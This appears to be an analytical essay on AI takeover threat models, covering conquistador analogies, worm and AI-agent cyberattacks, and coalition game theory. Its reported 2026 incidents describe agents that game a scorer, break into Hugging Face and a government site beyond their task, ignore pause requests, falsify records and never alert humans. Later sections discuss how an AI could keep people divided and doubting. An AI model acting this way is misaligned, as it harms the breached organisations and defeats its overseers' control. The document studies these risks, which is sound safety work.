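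He offers three counterexamples. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca Empire in Peru with 168 soldiers in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. All three knew little about the places they were attacking and quarrelled with their own side. They had better technology, but it was far from unbeatable. Many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

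Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they, unlike their opponents, had experience meeting and conquering unfamiliar peoples. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Besides winning battles, a conqueror offers people a leader they can expect others to follow. The conquering force can start small because each victory brings allies for the next fight.

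Kokotajlo infers that an AI could take over without godlike technology, perhaps with only better software, and that it might work through human allies, as Cortés worked through native ones. It could succeed despite knowing little about the world at first, if it learned quickly. Several AIs might succeed even while competing with one another, as the Spaniards did. He contrasts this with a report by Joe Carlsmith, which gives an AI only a 40 per cent chance of taking over even if it has escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage.

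He says he is not a historian, and that one set of cases "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive". The inference from conquistadors to AI also depends on an AI having the right kind of advantage, and he only guesses that superior intelligence could do for an AI what experience did for the conquistadors.

### Smallpox

Matthew Barnett, replying to the post, argued that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. Smallpox killed an Inca emperor and his heir, setting off a civil war, and the disease may have killed more than half the population within a few years. Barnett pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than the Aztecs' or Incas'. Africans had immunity to the same diseases as Europeans.

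Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have been hundreds or thousands of times stronger than the invaders. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and it played no part in Albuquerque's success. Barnett thought Kokotajlo misunderstood how epidemics do damage. When most of a society is dead, sick or caring for the sick, it may lose its leaders and its ability to organise, so its strength falls much further than its numbers.

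Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading three history books.

The dates in Mexico support Kokotajlo on the early part of the war, since Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered Tenochtitlan and absorbed Narváez's army before smallpox spread widely. They support Kokotajlo less on the outcome, because the Aztecs drove Cortés out at the end of those first fourteen months and he won only after the epidemic. Barnett may still exaggerate the collapse, since Tenochtitlan held out for almost three months under a new emperor and its defenders could still inflict serious defeats. Cortés also nearly lost his most important alliance because of the epidemic. When Maxixcatl died, a boy of twelve or thirteen succeeded him, and Xicotencatl's faction became the strongest in Tlaxcala. Cortés hanged Xicotencatl shortly before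 the siege, officially for desertion, though Hassig thinks the real motive was political.

So smallpox cannot explain how Cortés got his allies, but nobody can say with confidence that he would have taken the city without it.

### Peru, the Portuguese ports and the missing failures

Peru is little help in separating the causes, because Pizarro arrived during both an epidemic and the end of a civil war. He captured the emperor, Atahualpa, in an ambush, gave orders through him, killed him, and then allied with some Inca generals. The Spaniards later ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, who escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. Spanish control was complete only in 1572, forty years after the invasion.

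The Portuguese ports are a better test, because neither plague nor civil war helped Albuquerque. He was usually outnumbered, sometimes faced enemies with more cannon, and relied on local allies whose quarrels he exploited, so that much of the pattern does not depend on an epidemic. But this is also the only case in which no empire fell. Albuquerque wanted ports, and most of the states he fought kept their inland territory. One commenter on the AI Impacts post also argued that Portuguese ships could sail against the monsoon winds when local fleets could not, so the Portuguese could choose when to attack and keep their garrisons supplied. If so, Albuquerque had local superiority at sea, and his victories are less surprising than the total numbers on each side suggest.

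Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked only successes. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period could hardly be a coincidence. He had guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third case, and he found Albuquerque when he looked for one. He added that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, so there were no comparable failures to leave out.

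This is a good answer to the suggestion that all three were merely lucky. It is weaker evidence of how often small expeditions succeed, because Kokotajlo searched for another success and did not count attempts. Asked about failures at the talk, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He also thought some attempts on India had probably failed. The Maya are another difficult case, because they had no single empire or capital and the Spaniards took until 1697 to conquer the last of their kingdoms. Division gave an invader potential allies, but it also meant that he could not take over a whole region by capturing one ruler or city.

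### Whose war was it?

Many historians think it is a mistake to describe the war as a conquest by a few hundred Spaniards. Restall calls it the Spanish-Aztec War and treats the Spaniards as one small faction in a Tlaxcalan-led struggle for central Mexico. Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, likewise sees a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards then exploited. On this view, Tlaxcala did at least as much as Cortés to bring about their alliance.

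Kokotajlo can accept most of this, since he already says that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy and that about 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native. But it weakens his comparison of 500 Spaniards with an empire of millions, because a very large coalition defeated the Aztecs, with the Spaniards supplying some unusually useful weapons and, later, ships. There were also more than 500 Spaniards. By Restall's count, 2,600 to 3,000 landed during the war, and about two-thirds of them died. Kokotajlo's claim that Cortés more or less finished the conquest without support from home therefore needs qualifying, even if most of the newcomers did not come as part of a crown plan to help him.

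It also leaves open why the Spaniards, and not the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the two sides understood their alliance differently. A victorious city in central Mexico normally took tribute and left the losers to govern themselves, so the Tlaxcalans could expect to gain from the Aztecs' defeat without giving up their independence. Spain, however, was building an empire that controlled its subjects directly.

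In return for their help, the Tlaxcalans kept partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, and native nobles still governed Mexico City under a Spanish viceroy in 1620. But disease and forced labour killed about 90 per cent of the native population in the first eighty years, while settlers kept arriving from Spain. Smallpox and later diseases may therefore have done more to help the Spanish keep Mexico than to help them take Tenochtitlan. By the time the Tlaxcalans could see what kind of empire they had helped to create, the Aztecs could no longer help them resist it.

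## Computer attacks at machine speed, 2003–2026

Cortés took two years to build an army out of former opponents. A computer worm can do something similar in minutes. The program breaks into a machine, copies itself there, and uses that machine to attack others. The defenders are divided because thousands of companies, universities and government offices run their own computers. Most learn of an attack only when it reaches them or somebody warns them. Their time to combine is how long they take to share what they know and act on it.

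### Ten minutes in January 2003

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. NANOG's notice to network operators, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), gave a preliminary count of at least 75,000 infected machines.

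At that rate, one infected machine becomes tens of thousands in a little over two minutes. The Code Red worm of 2001, which doubled every 37 minutes, would have needed nine or ten hours for the same growth (both figures are the author's own calculations). An administrator who heard about Code Red in the morning might still have disconnected a server in time. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, concludes that human response to Slammer was ineffective. The worm's growth slowed after about three minutes, but only because parts of the network had no capacity left to carry it. Slammer contained no code for stealing or destroying data, but it overloaded networks and disabled database servers.

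Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, and anyone who had installed it was safe. The defenders failed mainly because tens of thousands of machines still lacked the fix and ten minutes was too short to install it, rather than because information had not been shared.

Slammer found its victims by trying addresses at random, which kept it well below the theoretical limit on speed. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* cites a 2004 simulation in which a similar worm, starting with a list of vulnerable machines, reached 95 per cent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

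But Slammer could infect only machines with one particular flaw. Human attackers can look for another way in, but they work much more slowly. AI agents may be able to combine a worm's speed with some of a human attacker's ability to adapt.

### Thirty targets in 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that attackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

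The attackers succeeded in only a few cases. Claude sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

Some outside security researchers doubted that the operation was as autonomous or new as Anthropic said. They also complained that Anthropic's report left out the technical traces other defenders would need to look for the same intruders. That complaint matters here because Anthropic could see activity against all thirty targets, while each target could see only what happened on its own network. Anthropic said it notified the affected organisations during its investigation, but it did not publish its report until about two months after it first noticed the activity.

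### A simulated company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can get by themselves in simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with results from a much harder network called Zero Energy. This network has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in for the models to find.

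The table's run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and its times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
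| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One run took five hours and 18 minutes, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network and had expected it to last much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error let them start from a better position than intended. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. The lack of a team matters most when comparing speeds, because a team that watches its network day and night has a fair chance of noticing something within 15 hours, while one that reviews its alerts each morning may not.

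Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

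In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack the company.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym on 7 and 8 July. ExploitGym is a collection of tests in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not solve Zero Energy.

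OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But many of the tests were impossible, and one stuck agent found a place to leave a message for others and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have wanted to pass their tests. They quickly got the answers by cheating, but believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for it. They looked for a way to fool the scorer, and thought Hugging Face might have information about how it worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as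 wanting to help other agents.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found the answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details left exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it for the rest, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, about 30 hours after the first agent found the login details, a third agent ran its own commands on a server. By early on 12 July, the agents had spread through much more of Hugging Face's systems.

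Then, at about 01:30 UTC, most of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th.

### What each defender knew

OpenAI had some warning, but it was a divided defender even before another company became involved. Its agents had started leaving messages for one another in May, during training, and one of its teams noticed later that month. On 4 July heavy activity by agents made an internal service fail. Security staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and testing resumed. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and agents had a new one running within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals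 that the company missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face knew it was under attack but not by whom. The agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company's staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards hindered the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the staff instead used an openly available Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on their own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 events.

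Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police. At that point it still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, the day after one of its own security alerts, and announced it on 21 July.

The two companies therefore needed about ten days from when the agents first obtained the login details to put their information together. This was roughly eight times as long as the agents had needed to get from those details to running commands on Hugging Face's servers. From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's internal networks again, and on the 19th they gained full control of a group of its research computers. Hugging Face had published its announcement three days earlier. If OpenAI had recognised its own agents in the announcement, it might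 have stopped them before they gained control.

But the defenders were only partly beaten in detail. Hugging Face removed the intruders on the 13th without OpenAI's help, although fewer of them remained by then. The incident was also much closer to being preventable than Slammer. OpenAI was already using automatic systems to read the reasoning of many of its agents and flag dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't using them in these tests. It later found that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

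### How united were the agents?

The agents shared information very well. When the agent that had started the main message board met a copy that was working on the same test and had much more budget left, it sent its notes so the copy could continue the work.

That copy became the agents' most important early organiser. It split the problem of fooling the scorer into projects and assigned them to other agents, who often passed parts on. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work traceable to that copy. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as organisers and divided the work into what they called "lanes".

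The agents also made sacrifices for one another. The group could learn about the scorer from some experiments that were likely to make the agent running them fail its own test. Organisers looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to give up its own chance, but agreed when others urged it on. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have managed alone.

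The agents were less good at following one plan. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as permission. By 13 July impersonation was such a problem that some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 did so, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

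A few agents refused to take part, including one that concluded the activity was malicious. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. OpenAI says some agents took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. But of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, many after noting that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

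The agents had not been told about each other, but they were working together within hours. In 1796, Beaulieu and Colli spent weeks trying and failing to agree on where to put their armies. Most of the agents were copies of the same model with the same problem, and they usually gave up little by helping each other. This makes their cooperation less surprising, but large groups of AI agents may often be in the same position. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training in which it had taught some agents to work together.

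There is much less evidence on whether the agents would have stayed together under pressure. Nobody was trying to turn them against each other, and their goals rarely conflicted. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never joined the message board. Those that did were easy to mislead. One had stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems, but it went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An opponent who found the message board could probably have posted false orders there, much as the Germans used false radio messages against Rennenkampf in 1914.

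Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and more material than they could read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They warn that these copies made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, although all the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests.

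OpenAI also ran the agents in these tests with reduced safeguards, unlike the models that the public uses. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the usual instructions and software around its public models could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

### Twelve weeks in Australia

Many agents were involved in July, but a single agent also got into an Australian government website, and nobody there noticed. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

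Around four or five in the morning on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The site belongs to a different agency, Services Australia. The agent could see internal file names and statistics that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

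| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing past tests | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw | 88 |
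| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security bodies have heard by about this date | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI took almost a month to report what it had found. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI attributes the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which the security team checked once a day. The email sat there for about 36 hours, more than twice as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

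Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the Australian government's systems failed to detect the intrusion, and that the agent's activity may have affected three other health websites. The government might never have learned of the intrusion if OpenAI had not reviewed its old tests.

The agent tried one agency and then another, as a general might attack two separated armies in turn. To save the second agency, the first would have had to recognise the attack and send a warning within perhaps an hour, before dawn. People could hardly have done this, though automatic systems might have. An agent looking for statistics is not much like an invading army, and it did little known damage, but someone with worse intentions could have used the same flaw for the next twelve weeks.

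### Attacks that are not used up

Unlike an army, which loses men in every fight and can be in only one place at a time, a program is still intact after it breaks into a network, and whoever controls it can run a thousand copies at once. The attacker does not need a central position or a containing force, because it can reach every defender before any of them can help another.

Under the square law described earlier, 100 Blues can beat at most 300 Reds who are split into nine equal groups and fought one after another. If copying let all 100 Blues fight in nine places at the same time, each group of Reds would need at least 100 to hold out, so the Blues could beat almost 900. In general, against an enemy in N equal parts, copying raises the limit from √N times the attacker's size to N times.

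The second limit is the same under the linear law, where an ordinary army gains nothing by fighting a divided enemy one part at a time. Fighting all the battles also takes no longer than fighting one. These calculations are the author's own and only illustrate the effect of copying. Nobody has shown that Lanchester's equations describe computer attacks, where a single weakness can matter more than any difference in numbers.

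Copies also cost money. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, attacking 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000, which is cheap for a state or a large criminal group. If the attacker had enough computers, the median attack would still take about 15 hours. But the owners of those computers may notice the attack or turn the machines off. The attack on Hugging Face lost most of its force when most of its agents stopped running.

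A method of attack can also become useless once defenders discover it, because a victim that finds the weakness can tell the others, who can then close it. A software attacker that takes its targets in turn, as an army must, therefore risks warning the later ones. It does better to hit them all at once, before the warning spreads, as Slammer did.

### Fixes that can be copied

Defenders have the same advantage, because one person can write a fix and everyone with the same software can install it, whereas an army can't copy its fortifications for the rest of its coalition. For example, after its agents exploited an internal service, OpenAI told the service's maker in July about one of the flaws they had used. The maker could then protect other customers who had never heard of the agents.

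Fixing shared software does not correct a mistake that only one organisation has made in setting up its network. Attackers have to search for such mistakes separately in each network, and AI agents make this search much cheaper for both attackers and defenders. A company could test its own network for a few hundred dollars, starting with a map and the right to look anywhere. It would then have to repair what it found, which may mean interrupting services that people depend on.

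The following table compares how long the attacks took with how long the defenders took to share what they knew.

| Incident | Time for the attack | Time for defenders to share what they knew | Were they beaten separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | About 10 minutes | Fix public for six months, but not installed everywhere | Yes, where the fix was missing |
| Medicare website, 2026 | Perhaps an hour | 83 days until OpenAI's email | Yes |
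| Hugging Face, 2026 | About 30 hours to run commands on its servers | About 10 days | Partly |

The defenders in 2026 took much longer to share information than the agents took to attack, but most of that time was not technically necessary. OpenAI could have sent its email to Australia in August, and a telephone call would have saved another day and a half. In Hugging Face's case, working out whose agents they were took the longest, and OpenAI was best placed to discover that.

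Installing fixes is often slow as well. According to Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of known flaws in the devices that connect them to the internet, such as firewalls, over the year, and the median time to do so was 32 days. Those figures predate the Astra models, and some organisations may have become faster since. In December 2026, Haigh advised organisations to find and deal with weaknesses "within hours, not days", to take old systems offline if they could not protect them, and to make sure they could isolate a compromised system while keeping essential services running. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

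OpenAI has set a stricter deadline for its own agents. For the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been soon enough to stop the attack on Hugging Face, provided the alert came when OpenAI thinks it would have. It would have been too late to stop Slammer, which finished spreading in about 10 minutes.

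## Could a unified AI defeat a divided humanity?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted to pass a test. AI systems that wanted to take control from people altogether would be far more dangerous, and some writers think they could do it by exploiting human divisions. The argument has four premises:

1. Many capable AI systems will be misaligned at the same time.
2. Those systems will act together.
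3. Companies and governments will fail to combine against them in time.
4. Each success will leave the AI systems strong enough for the next one, until even a united humanity could no longer stop them.

Whether many systems will be misaligned depends mostly on how developers train them. The other premises concern coordination and strength. There is a respectable mathematical argument that a large majority should be safe even if it is divided.

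### If each side could copy the other

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, sets out this argument in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Suppose 100 players each choose an action while competing for shares of a fixed prize, and the shares always add up to one. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. The shares may also depend on some unknown fact about the world. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together.

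Suppose 20 of the players are AIs in a coalition and the other 80 are people. The people can divide into four groups of 20, each independently using the AIs' strategy. By symmetry, all five groups expect the same share of the prize, so the AIs expect 20 per cent and the people 80 per cent, whatever the unknown fact is. In general, if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, and knows its opponents' strategy, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize.

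Each of the four human groups must be as well coordinated as the AIs, but the groups don't have to agree or coordinate with one another. Taylor points out that a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. This doesn't hurt the humans here, because only members of the same group have to share secrets.

The guarantee rises in steps, from a half to two-thirds to three-quarters. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that the guarantee cannot be improved, because in some games a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize.

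A majority that acts as one can sometimes do much better. In another of Taylor's games, every player names a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number share the prize. If 51 players secretly pick a number at random and all name it, the other 49 can only guess, and together they can expect at most a thousandth of the prize. In Taylor's games, a divided majority can lose its power to crush a minority, but a large majority can still get roughly its proportional share even when divided.

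In 2019 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, coined the name "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that something like this holds in the real world. (Game theorists use "strategy stealing" for a proof that the second player in certain games cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could use it instead.) In Christiano's example, unaligned AIs control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people helped by aligned AIs control the rest. The people could split into 99 coalitions, each using the unaligned AIs' strategy, and expect to keep 99 per cent of the flexible influence, meaning influence that is useful for many aims, such as money.

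### Where copying fails

The real world is not symmetric. Taylor acknowledges that the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts, and that it isn't obvious how to copy a method suited to someone else's circumstances. People also need food and air, so an AI that needs neither can make threats that people cannot safely make in return. Carrying out such threats would reduce the resources at stake instead of dividing them.

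Surprise is another problem. If a hidden AI with 1 per cent of resources could destroy everyone else in one attack, people might have been able to strike first by the same method, but only if they had known that they had an opponent.

The ninth way Christiano listed in which his assumption could fail is that unaligned AIs might unite easily, while people might be unable to form 99 coalitions that work as efficiently. He thought this problem was manageable. One reason to agree is that people could use aligned AIs to negotiate for them and check that everyone keeps their promises, so human groups might become better at cooperating too.

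The damage depends on whether the inefficiency costs people something once or every year. If human coalitions got half as much influence as the AIs from the same resources, the AIs would end up with about 2 per cent of the total instead of 1. But suppose the AIs' resources grew by 20 per cent a year and people's by 10 per cent. The AIs would then overtake everyone else in about 53 years. If the AIs doubled their resources every year and people every two years, it would take just over 13. (These figures are the author's own, as are the other calculations below unless a source is named.)

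Joe Carlsmith raises a related worry in a talk about a future in which people have solved alignment. Agents with some good values, such as caring about beauty or preventing suffering, may compete less well than agents with "locust-like" values, who seek growth and power for their own sake. If so, people could not copy the most successful strategy without giving up the values they wanted influence to promote.

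### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that AI systems about as capable as skilled people working from a computer could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they cooperated.

Karnofsky bases his numbers on a report by Ajeya Cotra. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky compares that to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, and their numbers might reach billions.

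The exact figures come from a scenario in which such AI arrives around 2036, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But a company that can train a model can usually run a great many copies of it. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in two days for the tests that led to the July attack.

Karnofsky assumes, rather than argues, that AIs would coordinate. He says in a footnote that they would have many ways to do so, such as opening email accounts. This explains how they could communicate, but does little to explain why they would agree on a plan.

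He uses the assumption to answer a common objection, which is that if many companies and governments have AI, none of them will be able to defeat the rest. He thinks this objection works against many frightening stories about new weapons, but not against this one, because it doesn't matter that the AIs work for different owners if they cooperate against people. He also doubts that warning signs would lead to action in time. People who have mostly avoided hopeless attacks on their government can revolt very quickly once they see a chance of winning together, and he expects AIs to do the same.

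### Why people might not see a common enemy

Karnofsky describes a conflict with two clear sides. Thane Ruthenis, in *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI*, argues that people would never see it that way. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

Ruthenis's first reason is doubt. People who suspect a fire or an epidemic often hesitate, because they would look foolish if they overreacted. A capable AI could keep people hesitating by always having a harmless explanation for its actions and by staying useful to somebody, so that shutting it down would do obvious harm. Ruthenis thinks a society that is 90 per cent sure of a threat behaves very differently from one that is 99 per cent sure.

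His second reason is that there is no "we" to respond. An AI could offer help to a political movement, a company or a dictator in return for protection. If its existence became a partisan issue in the United States, Ruthenis expects about half of the politicians to take its side. It could also counter each scattered attempt to stop it, meeting hostile laws with lobbying and economic pressure with better business. He thinks an AI only slightly cleverer than people could manage this, and that people will have lost once its influence grows faster than they can reduce it, even if nobody notices at the time.

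One reader asked why a powerful AI would hide, when hiding takes longer than a direct attack. Ruthenis's story makes most sense for an AI that would lose an open fight. Like an outnumbered general, such an AI needs its enemies to stay apart.

The incidents of 2026 support Ruthenis only in part. Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it, and the Australian government did not know it had been attacked. But Hugging Face did not have to decide whether the intruders were misaligned before locking them out. Doubts about an AI's motives would matter much more if it gained power legally, through contracts and customers.

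### A model of divided movements

People may also fail to unite because each group would rather let others make the sacrifices. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models this problem mathematically. Both sides in the model are human: a "pro-human movement" that wants to limit AI to uses that help workers, and an "AI replacement movement" that opposes such limits.

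The pro-human movement has m equal parts and its opponent has n. The opponent's total strength is s times greater. The sides fight a series of battles, and each victory moves the front line forward by one place. In the basic version, a side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength of one of its parts, so the pro-human movement's chance is

p = 1/(1 + sm/n)

It wins the whole conflict if it wins n more battles than it has lost before it falls m behind. If x stands for sm/n, the probability of this is

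q = (1 − x^m)/(1 − x^(m+n))

or m/(m + n) when x is exactly 1. The table uses this formula for an opponent with ten parts.

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Chance of winning if the opponent is equally strong | Twice as strong | Four times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 39% |
| 3 | 97% | 79% | 8% |
| 5 | 97% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | about 0.0001% |

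A united movement has a 60 per cent chance of beating an opponent four times as strong, because it meets the opponent one part at a time. If the movement splits into three, it will almost certainly lose. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best if the opponent is strong enough.

Some division helps a weaker opponent, which does not happen under the square law, because a movement with three parts can lose the first battle and recover, while a movement with only one part is finished. The model leaves out attrition, so a side that wins five battles is as strong for the sixth as it was for the first. Park and Tegmark offer more general versions in which luck matters more or less, and in which attackers or defenders have an advantage.

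The second half of the model asks whether members will choose to unite. Each pays a cost c now if they do, and receives a benefit b in every later period if the movement wins. The members value each period less than the one before, at a discount rate r. Anyone can veto the agreement, and a member will do so if

(b/c) × (increase in q)/(e^r − 1) < 1

If a movement with two parts faces an opponent four times as strong, uniting would raise its chance of winning from 39 to 60 per cent. With a discount rate of 0.05, a member will agree to unite if the benefit in each period is at least about a quarter of the cost. With a rate of 1, the benefit must be eight times the cost.

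Park and Tegmark use the formula to predict which members will refuse. Some care little about the future, and others underestimate the harm or think they will gain from their own side's defeat. Members who think the opponent is either unbeatable or harmless also refuse, because they don't believe uniting will change the result. A movement may therefore need to frighten some members and reassure others, which is difficult because they all hear the same speeches.

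As evidence, Park and Tegmark describe campaigns by the packaging and plastics industries that promoted litter collection and recycling, which they think split environmentalists who wanted to clean up now from those who wanted less packaging. They also use three military examples: Italy in 1796, the Ottoman defeat in the First Balkan War of 1912–13, and Operation Compass, in which 36,000 British troops beat 150,000 Italians in North Africa in the winter of 1940–41. The Italians had camped too far apart to support one another, and the British took 130,000 prisoners. Under the square law, a British force of equal quality would have needed the Italians to be split into at least 18 equal parts and to fight them one at a time, so factors other than numbers must also have mattered a great deal.

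These examples show that division can be disastrous, but they don't test the predictions about who refuses to unite. Park and Tegmark also didn't look for divided sides that won, although the Balkan War example includes one. Four separate states defeated a single empire that had split up its army.

### From armies to AI agents

An army can separate two enemy armies by occupying the road between them. An AI usually cannot block communication between two companies in this way, but secrecy, rivalry, law and not knowing whom to warn already do much to keep companies and governments from coordinating. An AI could make this worse by sending false messages, as the Germans did by radio in 1914, or by taking over the networks that people use to communicate.

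A unified AI's advantage in speed depends on what it is trying to do. The July agents got into Hugging Face much faster than the two companies could combine their information. Building factories, power stations or weapons takes much longer, and thinking faster doesn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete. An AI that could win entirely through computers might therefore finish before its opponents united, while one that had to build an industry would give them months or years to do so.

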